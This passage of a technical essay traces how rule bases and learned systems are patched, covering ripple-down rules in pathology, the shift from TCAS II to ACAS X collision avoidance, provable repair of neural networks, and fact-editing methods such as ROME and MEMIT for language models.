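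The tree also depends on the order in which patients arrive. If case 41 had come before case 25, the expert would have compared case 41 with case 2. Both were ill, so the exception might have been "TSH high, so diagnosis 15". Case 25 would then have needed a further exception, "not ill, so diagnosis 11". Both trees diagnose these patients correctly, but for a later patient with a high TSH and nothing recorded about illness, the original tree gives 11 and the reordered one gives 15. Kang and colleagues found that results varied less with order in the version that allows several conclusions, perhaps because it compares each new rule with more stored cases.

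### What the structure cannot represent

An exception can only use facts in the record, so it can't separate two patients who may have identical records but different diagnoses. For such cases, Gaines and Compton suggest that the expert gather more data, give alternative diagnoses or add a new kind of feature. Experts at St Vincent's did add features as they wrote rules, which a learning program with a fixed list of features can't do. But someone must first decide what the record contains, and Preston and colleagues leave that job to ordinary software engineering.

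The structure of ripple-down rules suits some tasks poorly. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, by Compton, Preston and colleagues, explains that patches are easy to contain because the program passes through the rules only once. A task like XCON's needs repeated passes, so a patch to an early decision can change many later ones. The paper suggests storing partly completed cases with the rules to control this, but that was only a proposal at the time. The success of ripple-down rules in pathology is therefore weak evidence that Digital could have avoided rebuilding XCON.

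### Errors that nobody notices

The method depends on someone noticing a wrong conclusion. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2019), a product manual, limits the software's medical use to decision support and requires an expert to review every first-of-a-kind report before release. The expert may then let similar reports go out automatically. Compton describes one rule base for which pathologists raised the share of reports released without review to 14 percent after about 2,000 cases, 40 percent after 4,000 and 80 percent after 8,000.

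The software picks reports at random for continued checking, at a rate the experts choose. If they release 95 percent of the reports containing a certain comment without checking them, and the comment is wrong for ten patients, the chance that anyone reviews any of those ten reports is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and the reviewer still has to spot the mistake. Such checks hardly help with failures too rare to be seen in use.

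A rule can also become unreliable after experts have come to trust it. Gaines and Compton divided ten years of thyroid data into eight equal chronological parts and had Induct learn rules from each. The rules from the first part were wrong on 4.3 percent of the cases in the second and about 14 percent of those in the fifth, because changes in hospital procedures in 1984 had made later cases harder to predict from earlier ones. These results are a reason to make patching easy, but also not to relax the checks too far.

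Compton and colleagues tried to make the program flag its doubtful conclusions. For every rule, the program recorded the values that had appeared in each field of the patient's record, and it issued a warning when a new patient had a value outside them. They tested this with a simulated expert on 21,822 thyroid cases, starting from an empty rule base. When the expert corrected only the errors that came with a warning, the warnings missed 14 percent of the program's errors, leaving undetected errors in 0.4 percent of all cases. About 15 percent of cases triggered a false alarm. An expert would have had to review 17 or 18 percent of the cases instead of all of them.

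That would save a lot of work, but the program missed some errors. It failed to warn about 47 even when the simulated expert corrected every error, with or without a warning. The researchers examined these by hand, and nearly all involved results that were almost normal. One slightly abnormal value did not change the diagnosis, but several together did. The program gave no warning because each value had appeared in earlier cases. The patient in the dosing example with failing kidneys and a blocking drug would also trigger no warning if earlier cases had included patients with each condition alone. Checking pairs of values would catch more of these cases, but Compton and colleagues expected it to raise more false alarms.

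### The end of PEIRS

PEIRS went out of use for a different reason. St Vincent's installed a new hospital information system that couldn't send cases to a program like PEIRS or receive its interpretations. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* still lists the connection to a laboratory's information system as a major issue whenever Pacific Knowledge Systems installs its software. The ripple-down structure made PEIRS's rules easy to change, but PEIRS also depended on the system that supplied its cases. When the hospital replaced that system, it lost the use of about 2,000 rules, and adding exceptions to them could not restore the connection.

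## From TCAS II to ACAS X: replacing hand-written collision-avoidance rules

Engineers wrote the rules of the airborne Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) by hand and patched them for years. They then replaced its decision method in a successor, ACAS X, which looks up its decisions in a table that a computer calculated in advance. Researchers could run the old and new systems through the same simulated encounters.

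*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces the American requirement for TCAS to two collisions over California, in 1978 and 1986, that together killed 226 people. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must now carry a system of this kind. It is a last resort for when controllers and pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart.

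TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies. If another aircraft may become a threat, the pilots hear "Traffic, Traffic". If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, Climb" or an instruction not to descend. These advisories concern only vertical movement, and the pilots carry them out by hand.

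### How the rules choose an advisory

The main quantity in the TCAS rules is tau, the time to closest approach:

tau = distance between the aircraft ÷ speed at which they are closing

Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have a tau of 30 seconds. But two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots have a tau of 90 seconds, even though a small turn could bring them together almost at once. TCAS therefore also uses a "modified tau", which is always shorter than tau and falls to zero once the other aircraft is within a set distance.

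Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, describe the main steps:

1. TCAS checks whether modified tau is below a time limit.
2. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether the aircraft will be too close in altitude.
3. If both tests show a threat, it calculates the result of a climb and of a descent at 1,500 feet per minute. It assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It prefers the direction that doesn't cross the other aircraft's altitude, provided that this gives enough separation.
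4. It picks the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives enough separation.

The limits vary with altitude. One low-altitude setting used 20 seconds for the first test, 600 feet for the second and 300 feet for the separation an advisory should achieve. TCAS repeats its calculations as the encounter develops and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units exchange messages so that they don't send both crews in the same direction.

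These steps are fairly simple, but complexity comes from the many extra rules that handle noisy measurements, slow pilots, several threats at once and aircraft that change course.

### Twenty years of revisions

Chludzinski (1999) recounts the history of the early patches in *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7*. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped develop TCAS and tested new versions for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The tests counted near-collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically while close horizontally.

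Version 6.02, which the FAA made compulsory at the end of 1993, gave too many nuisance alerts. Some airlines had already adopted version 6.04, which gave fewer because it protected a smaller space around the aircraft. In simulation, however, 6.04 caused more near-collisions that would not have happened without TCAS. They became more frequent in every type of encounter where either version had caused any. In one type they rose from 0.4 to 2.0 percent of encounters. (The simulations used worst-case timing, so these are not rates for real flights.)

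Soon after version 6.04 came out in late 1992, engineers discovered that both versions of TCAS could send an aircraft through another's altitude unnecessarily, a problem they called the "Seattle encounter". Version 6.04a fixed this, and the FAA required it on all aircraft with TCAS by the end of 1994.

Version 7 was a much larger revision, with more than 300 changes. Its most important new feature let TCAS reverse its advisories when both aircraft carried the system. Earlier versions couldn't do this once the two units had coordinated their directions, so a pilot who followed TCAS had little protection if the other pilot didn't.

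A standards committee approved a draft in May 1997. In Lincoln's subsequent tests, the advisories reversed several times in some encounters, and most of these encounters ended in a near-collision. The next draft allowed only one reversal per encounter. Three more safety problems emerged in certification tests, including late or missing advisories when another aircraft suddenly appeared on the sensors. The fixes caused near-collisions in types of encounter that had previously had none, and engineers had to revise one of the fixes. The committee accepted the result in November 1998, four years after work began.

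The patches fixed most of the failures they were tested on. Lincoln had picked 30 encounters to represent the ways 6.04a failed, and the November 1997 draft of version 7 resolved 27 or 28 of them, depending on which altitude tracker it used. In the encounter type where 6.04 had raised the rate from 0.4 to 2.0 percent, version 7 lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8 percent. That was still worse than 6.02, although the total over all encounter types was better.

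On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the crew told to climb descended because a controller had instructed them to. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by switching the other crew's advisory from descend to climb. Version 7 had introduced such reversals partly for situations like this, but its rules did not permit one here.

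Version 7.1 corrected the reversal rules. It contained few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013). FlightGlobal reports that Europe made it compulsory in 2015, 13 years after the collision.

### The case for a new design

By 2010 Lincoln's researchers were arguing that this way of working had reached its limits. The TCAS rules contained many hand-tuned numbers and "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". A recent correction to the part that estimates when two aircraft might lose horizontal separation had caused unexpected effects elsewhere in the logic. The rules were written in pseudocode, a program-like notation. Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, said that "a small set of people really understand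 the pseudocode" (Flight Safety Foundation, 2014).

Forgetting why a rule exists is a stronger reason to rebuild a system than ugly code. An engineer who doesn't know the rule's purpose can't tell whether a new flight procedure has made it unnecessary, or whether removing it would bring back an old failure. Simulation helps only if it includes the encounter that the rule was written for. However, the rule may still be useful, and a new design can lose its benefit without anyone noticing.

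TCAS also gave many alerts to aircraft that were safely apart. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of recorded alerts in busy American terminal areas came during normal operations. About half came from a common procedure in which two aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically while the pilots keep each other in sight. Planned changes to air traffic control would bring aircraft closer together and cause more of these alerts.

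The logic was also tied to one kind of sensor. Many aircraft now broadcast their satellite-derived position through a system called ADS-B. Some TCAS units used these broadcasts to follow traffic, but switched back to transponder replies well before issuing an advisory. Small aircraft could not use TCAS without a costly redesign, because it needs a lot of power and its advisories require a strong climb.

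### Calculating the advisories in advance

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of choices under uncertainty. The model has four parts:

- **States:** the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time to closest approach, and the advisory now in force.
- **Actions:** the possible advisories, including none.
- **Transition probabilities:** for each state and action, the chance of each state that could follow a second later. These cover slow pilots and unexpected manoeuvres.
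- **Costs:** a very large cost for a near-collision, and small ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach. Let J₀(s) be the cost of ending in state s, which is large for a near-collision and zero otherwise. Then, for t steps before closest approach:

Jₜ(s) = the minimum over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Jₜ₋₁(s′) ]

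Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The best action for a state is the one with the lowest total. The computer solves the last step first, uses those answers to solve the step before it, and so on back to the first step. This takes every possible path into account without listing each one.

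The 2012 model had up to 10 million states. An ordinary desktop computer filled the table in about ten minutes. The table took up 300 megabytes, which would not have been practical when engineers first designed TCAS. In flight, ACAS X only has to look up the cost of each action, interpolate between table entries, and choose the action with the lowest cost.

### A worked example

In a small invented example, two aircraft will pass each other in two steps, and their altitudes differ by a multiple of 100 feet. If they are at the same altitude when they pass, the penalty is 100. Each step with an advisory in force adds a penalty of 5.

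With no advisory, our aircraft stays at the same relative altitude with probability 0.2, rises 100 feet with probability 0.4 and falls 100 feet with probability 0.4. After a "climb" advisory, it rises 100 feet with probability 0.9 and stays at the same relative altitude with probability 0.1, because the pilot is slow to respond. A "descend" advisory has the same probabilities, except that the aircraft falls instead of rising.

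Suppose the aircraft are level one step before passing. Doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Advising a climb has an expected penalty of 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15, so it is better. If our aircraft is 100 feet above, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 100 = 40 for doing nothing and only 5 for advising a climb.

Two steps before passing, the computer uses these answers. For level aircraft:

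- no advisory: 0.2 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 7
- climb: 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 11

The full table, with the cost of each best action in brackets, is:

| Our aircraft's position | Two steps before passing | One step before passing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 feet above | no advisory (2) | no advisory (0) |
| 100 feet above | climb (5.5) | climb (5) |
| level | no advisory (7) | climb or descend (15) |

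The positions below the other aircraft mirror these, with "descend" in place of "climb".

The surprising entry is for level aircraft two steps out, where the best action is to wait. In this example our aircraft will probably drift up or down, and then it will be clear which way to send it. The real calculation produced a similar gap in the alerting region, a delay that the TCAS rules did not have. The gap surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

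Waiting leaves a 2 percent chance of a near-collision, compared with 1 percent for climbing at once, but it needs only one step under an advisory instead of two. If the penalty for each step under an advisory falls from 5 to 0.5, the total penalty is 2.5 for waiting and 2.0 for climbing, so the table changes to an immediate climb. The computer finds the best action for given penalties, but people have to decide how much added risk to accept for fewer unnecessary alerts.

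### Uncertain measurements

The aircraft never knows its exact state. ACAS X therefore keeps a set of possible states with a probability b(s) for each, and updates these every second when a new measurement arrives:

new b(s′) is proportional to P(measurement | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum predicts where the aircraft should be now, and the first factor gives more weight to states that fit the new measurement. ACAS X then averages the table's costs over the possible states.

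In the example, suppose that two steps remain and, according to the sensors, our aircraft is equally likely to be level with the other aircraft or 100 feet above it. In the table, waiting costs 7 in either case. Climbing costs 11 if the aircraft are level and 5.5 if ours is above, an average of 8.25, so ACAS X would wait. If the probability of being above rises to 80 percent, the average cost of climbing falls to 6.6 and ACAS X would advise a climb.

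TCAS works from a single best estimate of each aircraft's state and relies on extra rules and wide margins to cover the error. ACAS X keeps the uncertainty separate, as a set of possible states. This makes sensors easier to change, because a better sensor narrows that set.

### Tuning the costs

Engineers no longer wrote rules for particular encounters, but they still had to choose the costs and the probability models. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. In the first round, ACAS X reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to prevent the near-collision.

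The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. Lincoln had found multiple reversals in version 7 of TCAS in 1997, and the remedy then had also been to allow only one. TCAS had many rules that discouraged reversals, and the team had to build the same restriction into the new design. They could do this quickly because people still knew that pilots find reversals confusing and had a test for them, whereas a forgotten lesson would have been harder to recover.

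Other corrections followed the same pattern. The first three rounds produced fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more disruptive climbs and descents, so the engineers added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. Early versions also gave 38 percent more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. The team built a variant with its own table for those approaches.

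This is still patching, but of costs instead of rules. Engineers looked at bad encounters and changed the costs to prevent them, much as McDermott had corrected XCON's rules after seeing bad configurations. But unlike a ripple-down exception, a new cost can change any entry in the table. Raising the cost of reversals, for example, may affect encounters that never involved one. The team therefore reran all its simulations after each round of changes and looked at hundreds of individual encounters by hand.

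The ACAS X prototype went through nine rounds of changes in fifteen months, while TCAS II version 7.1 took nearly six years. The comparison overstates ACAS X's speed advantage, because nobody had to approve the prototype for passenger flights. Still, the engineers could try a new set of costs without working out by hand how it would interact with every old rule.

### Comparisons with TCAS II

The usual safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Holland and colleagues estimated it using millions of encounters from a model of American airspace, which Lincoln had built from nine months of radar data. The ratio was 3.60 percent for TCAS and 1.48 percent for ACAS X. These figures include near-collisions that the system itself causes, which ACAS X also roughly halved.

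To compare alerts, the team replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted. ACAS X gave 59 percent fewer alerts according to the paper's summary, but 50 percent fewer according to its text. Disruptive climbs and descents fell by 28 percent, and reversals by about two-thirds. Advisories that had to be strengthened later rose by 6 percent, because ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory predicted to be safe. Since TCAS had alerted in every encounter, the test can't reveal new alerts where TCAS would have stayed silent, so it is better suited to measuring nuisance alerts than total alerts.

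Later results showed a smaller reduction in alerts. In 2014, Castle reported that a newer version of ACAS X, which also used ADS-B, had 40 to 60 percent of the near-collision probability of TCAS 7.1 and gave 30 to 40 percent fewer alerts.

Most of these figures come from people who were developing ACAS X. *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (van Beek, 2021) is a more independent check. It compared TCAS with ACAS Xa, the variant for large aircraft, in a simulator called CAVEAT, systematically varying the altitude, course and speed in the encounters. ACAS Xa generally had fewer near-collisions, but it was more sensitive to assumptions about pilots and altitude errors. For instance, doubling the average delay before pilots acted roughly doubled its near-collision probability, while TCAS was generally less affected. ACAS Xa's probability can still be lower than TCAS's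 after doubling, because it started lower, but its advantage depends partly on how pilots actually behave.

### Checking the table

Engineers can inspect and debate the costs and models behind ACAS X, which was difficult with TCAS II rules whose reasons had been lost. They can't read the ACAS X table the same way, because no one wrote down reasons for its entries. Kochenderfer and colleagues recognised in 2010 that safety authorities would have to trust the method that generated the logic as well as test the logic.

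One advantage of a table is that a program can go through all of it. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues did this with the development team in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). For each advisory, they worked out where the other aircraft could be without any risk of a near-collision if it flew straight and the pilot followed the advisory. They proved these "safe regions" correct with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument. Then they compared the regions with the table, whose two parts combine to give about 648.6 billion cases.

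Assuming that pilots took three seconds to react, in 97.7 percent of cases either the table's advisory was provably safe or no advisory could be proved safe. In the remaining 2.3 percent, about 15 billion cases, a safer advisory was available. These are percentages of table entries, many of which describe situations that rarely occur, so they don't measure the chance of a bad advisory in flight.

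In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both carry on, they cross altitudes while still well apart horizontally. Under the table's advisory not to climb, the first aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the other descends to within 67 feet of its altitude as they pass. The main cause was a poor estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers set about improving. Simulations of typical traffic could easily have missed this case.

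The proof assumed that the other aircraft never turned or changed its vertical speed, and that our pilot followed one advisory forever. In many of the counterexamples, ACAS X would have corrected itself with a later advisory. The comparison covered the points stored in the table but not the interpolated values between them, and it left out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) later extended the proofs to cases where the other aircraft manoeuvres within set limits, even in the worst possible way. Those proofs show which advisories are safe under the model, but someone still has to compare them with the table in use. For ACAS Xu, the variant for drones, researchers have also compressed the tables into neural networks, which are harder to check.

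### Approval and service

The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe finished the standard for ACAS Xa in September 2018, according to Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*. The rebuilt system needed its own patch within a year. *ED-256 Ch. 1* (2019), a notice from the European standards body EUROCAE, announced changes "to correct issues found during first implementations".

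European approval took longer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency began its rule-making in December 2019, according to its *NPA 2023-04* (2023). The resulting law came into force on 10 March 2025. It lets airlines carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS 7.1 and doesn't require anyone to replace a working unit.

At the end of 2021, van Beek wrote that TCAS II was still the only such system in use. By May 2026, Bianco was describing ACAS Xa as flying on commercial aircraft and replacing TCAS as airlines renewed their electronics, but he gave no fleet numbers. Morast's October 2026 article for pilots, *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, still treats TCAS as current equipment and recommends combining it with ADS-B.

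The slow changeover is tolerable because the old system is good. In Lincoln's American model, TCAS already prevented more than 96 percent of near-collisions. Castle said in 2014 that there had been no commercial midair collision since TCAS became mandatory, which leaves out Überlingen but was a fair description of American airline travel. That American record ended in January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people (Zoldi, 2025, *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level*).

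Lowering collision risk in the airspace of 2009 was a weaker reason to develop ACAS X than the need to handle new airspace and aircraft to which the old rules could not be adapted. In simulation, ACAS X prevents more than half of the near-collisions that remain with TCAS, but those are a small share of the original danger. FlightGlobal reports that TCAS is incompatible with planned airspace in which aircraft fly closer together, and that ACAS Xa is essential for it. Small aircraft and drones also need logic suited to their own sensors and climb rates, which engineers can produce by recalculating the ACAS X table with different models.

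The engineers also limited what they rebuilt. ACAS Xa uses the same kinds of advisory and the same cockpit displays as TCAS, so pilots need little new training. It also uses the same messages to coordinate with other aircraft, so old and new units can operate together throughout the changeover. Meanwhile, TCAS continued to receive patches. The correction for Überlingen became compulsory in Europe six years after work on the replacement formally began and ten years before European airlines could use the replacement.

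## Editing a trained neural network to correct specific errors

An engineer who finds a wrong entry in an ACAS X table can overwrite it without changing the others. For ACAS Xu, the version for drones, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the tables, and these networks have no entries to overwrite. One of them, N2,9, takes five numbers that describe an encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The scores depend on 13,350 adjustable parameters, most of which are weights that set how strongly one neuron affects another. The network uses the same weights for a huge number of encounters, so changing one to correct the advice in one encounter can change the advice in many others.

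An engineer could still put a rule in front of the network. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits but fails when the image is foggy. They stored 100 foggy digits in a lookup table with the right answers. This corrected those 100 and broke nothing, but didn't help with any of 9,000 other foggy digits. A ripple-down exception covers more cases because an expert picks a feature that similar patients share, such as "patient ill". Such a feature is much harder to name when the input is 784 pixel values.

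The same paper also tests REASSURE, an earlier method that adds a small extra network for each faulty region of inputs. Correcting 500 such regions increased one digit-reading network from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million. The enlarged network took a minute to read one image and was no more accurate than before on foggy digits outside those regions.

### Repair as a linear program

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) calculate a change to the network's weights instead of training it further. They state what the output must be for certain inputs, then look for the smallest change to one layer that meets those requirements.

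An invented network with two neurons shows the method. It takes a number x and returns a number y:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 2)
y = 1 × h₁ − 2 × h₂

Each neuron is off, with an output of zero, until x is large enough. Suppose that y should be at least 1.6 when x is 3, but the network gives 1. At that input h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 1. If the repair adds a to the first output weight and b to the second, the requirement is:

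3(1 + a) + (−2 + b) ≥ 1.6, which simplifies to 3a + b ≥ 0.6

This is a linear program, meaning that every requirement is a linear inequality, and standard software solves these quickly. The smallest total change is a = 0.2 and b = 0, but this change also alters y at x = 1. If that output has to stay at 1, a must be 0, and the smallest repair is b = 0.6.

| x | Original y | Smallest repair | Repair that protects x = 1 |
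|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Protecting x = 1 makes the change at x = 4 larger. If the outputs at x = 1 and x = 4 must both stay exactly the same, a and b must both be 0, so no repair of this layer exists. The software would prove this, so engineers could avoid wasting time trying to patch the layer.

Both repairs also guarantee that y is at least 1.6 for every x between 2 and 3. No neuron switches on or off in that range, so y follows a straight line and stays at or above 1.6 as long as it does so at both ends. For a larger network, Sotoudeh and Thakur divide the region into pieces within which no neuron switches, then impose the requirement at the corners of each piece.

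Layers further from the output are harder to repair because changing their weights also changes the inputs at which neurons switch on or off. In the example, replacing the −2 inside h₂ with −3 raises y at x = 3 from 1 to 3. Replacing it with −4 has no further effect because h₂ is already off, but a linear program would predict 5. Sotoudeh and Thakur solve this by keeping two copies of the network. The original copy determines which neurons are on. They repair only the second copy, which calculates the output, so the output changes linearly with the weights of whichever layer they choose.

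### Repairing a collision-avoidance network

Earlier researchers had proved that N2,9 violates a safety property called φ8. The property covers a certain range of positions and speeds in which the two aircraft are well separated in altitude and the last advisory was a weak left turn. In these cases, the network must either repeat that advisory or report "clear of conflict", but N2,9 sometimes advises something else.

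Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten random two-dimensional slices to repair from the region that φ8 covers, each containing violations. They could not repair the whole region because it has five dimensions, and for a network of this size they could find the switching points only along lines and two-dimensional slices. A linear program can't express a choice between two advisories, so at each corner they required whichever of the two the network already scored higher.

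The repair took 21 seconds, and the repaired network provably satisfies φ8 everywhere on the ten slices. Outside the slices, the repair could only be tested on samples. It corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other violations, leaving 290, and broke none of 5,466 sampled points that the network had handled correctly. Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the faulty examples, left only 216 of the other violations but broke 650 of the correct points. After 78 minutes, it had also raised the number of errors on its own training examples from 3 to 181.

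Real encounters are not confined to the ten slices, so the 290 remaining violations matter. The repair was still a good fix for the whole class of errors, since it corrected about 95 percent of the violations that were not used to make it.

The advantage over fine-tuning was less consistent elsewhere. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image-recognition network with 727,626 parameters so that it recognised all 752 photographs in a set that such networks often get wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 points for fine-tuning. In a test on foggy digits, however, one fine-tuning setting raised accuracy on new foggy images by 60 points, compared with 46 for the best provable repair, though another fine-tuning setting lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31 points. A provable repair guarantees correct outputs only for the inputs it was given,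 and a well-tuned method with no guarantee can do better on average.

### Larger regions and larger networks

Tao and colleagues later found a way to repair an ordinary network without keeping a second copy. They changed N2,9 in 102 seconds so that it provably satisfies all five safety properties that apply to it for every valid input. For a network this small, an engineer can correct a whole class of failures and prove that none remain.

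The proof covers only the five properties, which don't determine the best advisory for every encounter. The repaired network could still give worse advice than before when the properties permit several advisories. Tao and colleagues measured side effects by checking the same safety properties, not by comparing the advice with the original tables. After a narrower repair of 24 small regions, 0.6 percent of about 284 million points that had satisfied the properties no longer did.

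They also repaired image networks with 60 million and 144 million parameters, correcting errors on 50 photographs at a time and losing at most 1.3 points of accuracy. The results were much worse for networks whose neurons switch on gradually, as in language models such as GPT-3. Correcting a small network of that kind on 100 foggy digits lowered its accuracy on clear digits by 42 points.

In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), Tao and Thakur tested their method on 423 cases of a network violating a stated property, taken from a competition for network-checking software. It repaired every one within 45 seconds. They couldn't measure the effect on accuracy because the competition supplies no data for that. In another test, they made BERT, a 12-layer language network, give provably stable answers on 66 film-review sentences, and its accuracy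 fell from 84.1 to 83.5 percent.

Correcting wrong answers in such networks has caused a greater loss of accuracy on other inputs. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired two versions of BERT that classify sentences, using sentences that other researchers had altered slightly to fool them. Each test had 47 to 108 altered sentences, and the repair corrected the answers to all of them. It also preserved the answers to 200 to 800 other sentences that the team had chosen to protect. On sentences in neither group, accuracy fell from 98 or 99 percent to between 84 and 93 percent. When the team protected no sentences, accuracy fell almost to zero.

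Most of these methods limit the calculation by changing only a small part of the network. Hsu and colleagues changed one layer, just before the last, and *RepTran* (2026) describes an earlier method for image networks that changes only the last. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) applied provable repair to the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3, but the guarantee covered only how much each word in particular sentences contributes to the output, not the answers.

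Besides being limited by network size, all of these methods need someone to write the requirement as inequalities, usually on the network's outputs. This is possible for a turn advisory, but a hospital cannot write "follows the new guideline" as inequalities.

### Changing a fact in a language model

Methods for editing facts in language models offer no proof that the correction works. Suppose a guideline changes the first-choice drug for a condition from drug A to drug B, and a hospital's language model still recommends drug A. ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022, tries to replace that one association.

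Inside each layer of the model, a table of weights W multiplies a list of numbers k and returns another list, Wk, which influences the words that follow. ROME treats k as a key and Wk as the information stored under it. It takes the key k* that the model produces when it reads the name of the condition, and searches for a value v* that would make the model answer "drug B". It then changes the weights so that this key returns this value:

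new W = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ

Here u is a list of numbers scaled so that u·k* = 1. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Mathematicians call this a rank-one update, because it pushes every output in the same direction. For any other key k:

change in output = (u·k) × (v* − Wk*)

An edit therefore affects another fact to the extent that u overlaps with that fact's key. ROME chooses u to keep this overlap small for keys that are common in ordinary text. For example, if keys had two numbers and both k* and u were (1, 0), a related condition with the key (0.6, 0.8) would receive 60 percent of the change. The model's answer for that condition might then move towards drug B even though the condition's guideline has not changed. A condition with the key (0, 1) would be unaffected.

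MEMIT, from the same group, edits many facts at once. It looks for a single change D that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ |(W + D)k − v|² over the new facts + λ × Σ |Dk|² over existing keys

The first sum measures how far the new facts are from their intended values, and the second measures how much the edit disturbs everything else. The number λ sets the balance between them. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

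### How well the edits work

Published tests of such methods reported success rates of about 96 percent. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on questions that a model had answered wrongly, making each correction on a fresh copy of Llama-2-7b-chat. The average success rate was 38.5 percent, lowered by two methods that did very badly. The best method, a restricted kind of fine-tuning, corrected 61 percent of the questions, and ROME corrected 58.5 percent.

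Most of the difference came from how earlier researchers had tested edited models. They gave the model the correct earlier words of each answer while it produced the later ones, so a wrong first word could not lead to a wrong sentence. They also cut each answer off at the length of the correct one. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, an edited model replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", but the earlier tests would have scored only the first two words. For ROME on Llama-3-8b, letting the model finish its answer lowered the success rate from 95 to 48 percent in one comparison. If a hospital's model names drug B after an edit but then gives the dose of drug A, the edit has not corrected the error.

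Repeated edits did much more damage. After 1,000 edits, made one at a time, the average success rate was about 10 percent. ROME and MEMIT scored close to zero on every model tested. Models edited with the fine-tuning method still answered about 40 percent of the edited questions correctly, but they kept their earlier answers to at most 20 percent of unrelated questions. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, but no method reached 30 percent that way. In a smaller trial with five groups of 20 edits, later groups quickly undid the edits in the first.

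A revised guideline is hard to edit into a network because it changes many facts about one subject, such as the drug, its dose, the tests to run first and the exceptions for pregnancy. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studies several edits to the same subject. Its new method scored 67.3 percent on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 successive edits but 59.2 percent after 40, and a long guideline could easily need more than 40.

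### Protecting what the model already knows

*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects existing knowledge more strictly than MEMIT, which balances new facts against old ones. It allows only changes that have almost no effect on the keys of a large sample of existing knowledge. In the two-number example, protecting the key (0.6, 0.8) means choosing u = (1, −0.75). The new fact still receives the full change, and the protected one receives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But the key (0, 1), which the original edit did not affect, now receives 75 percent of the change in the opposite direction. As in the two-neuron network, protecting one input moved the side effects to another. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room for harmless changes, but each protected fact uses some of that room.

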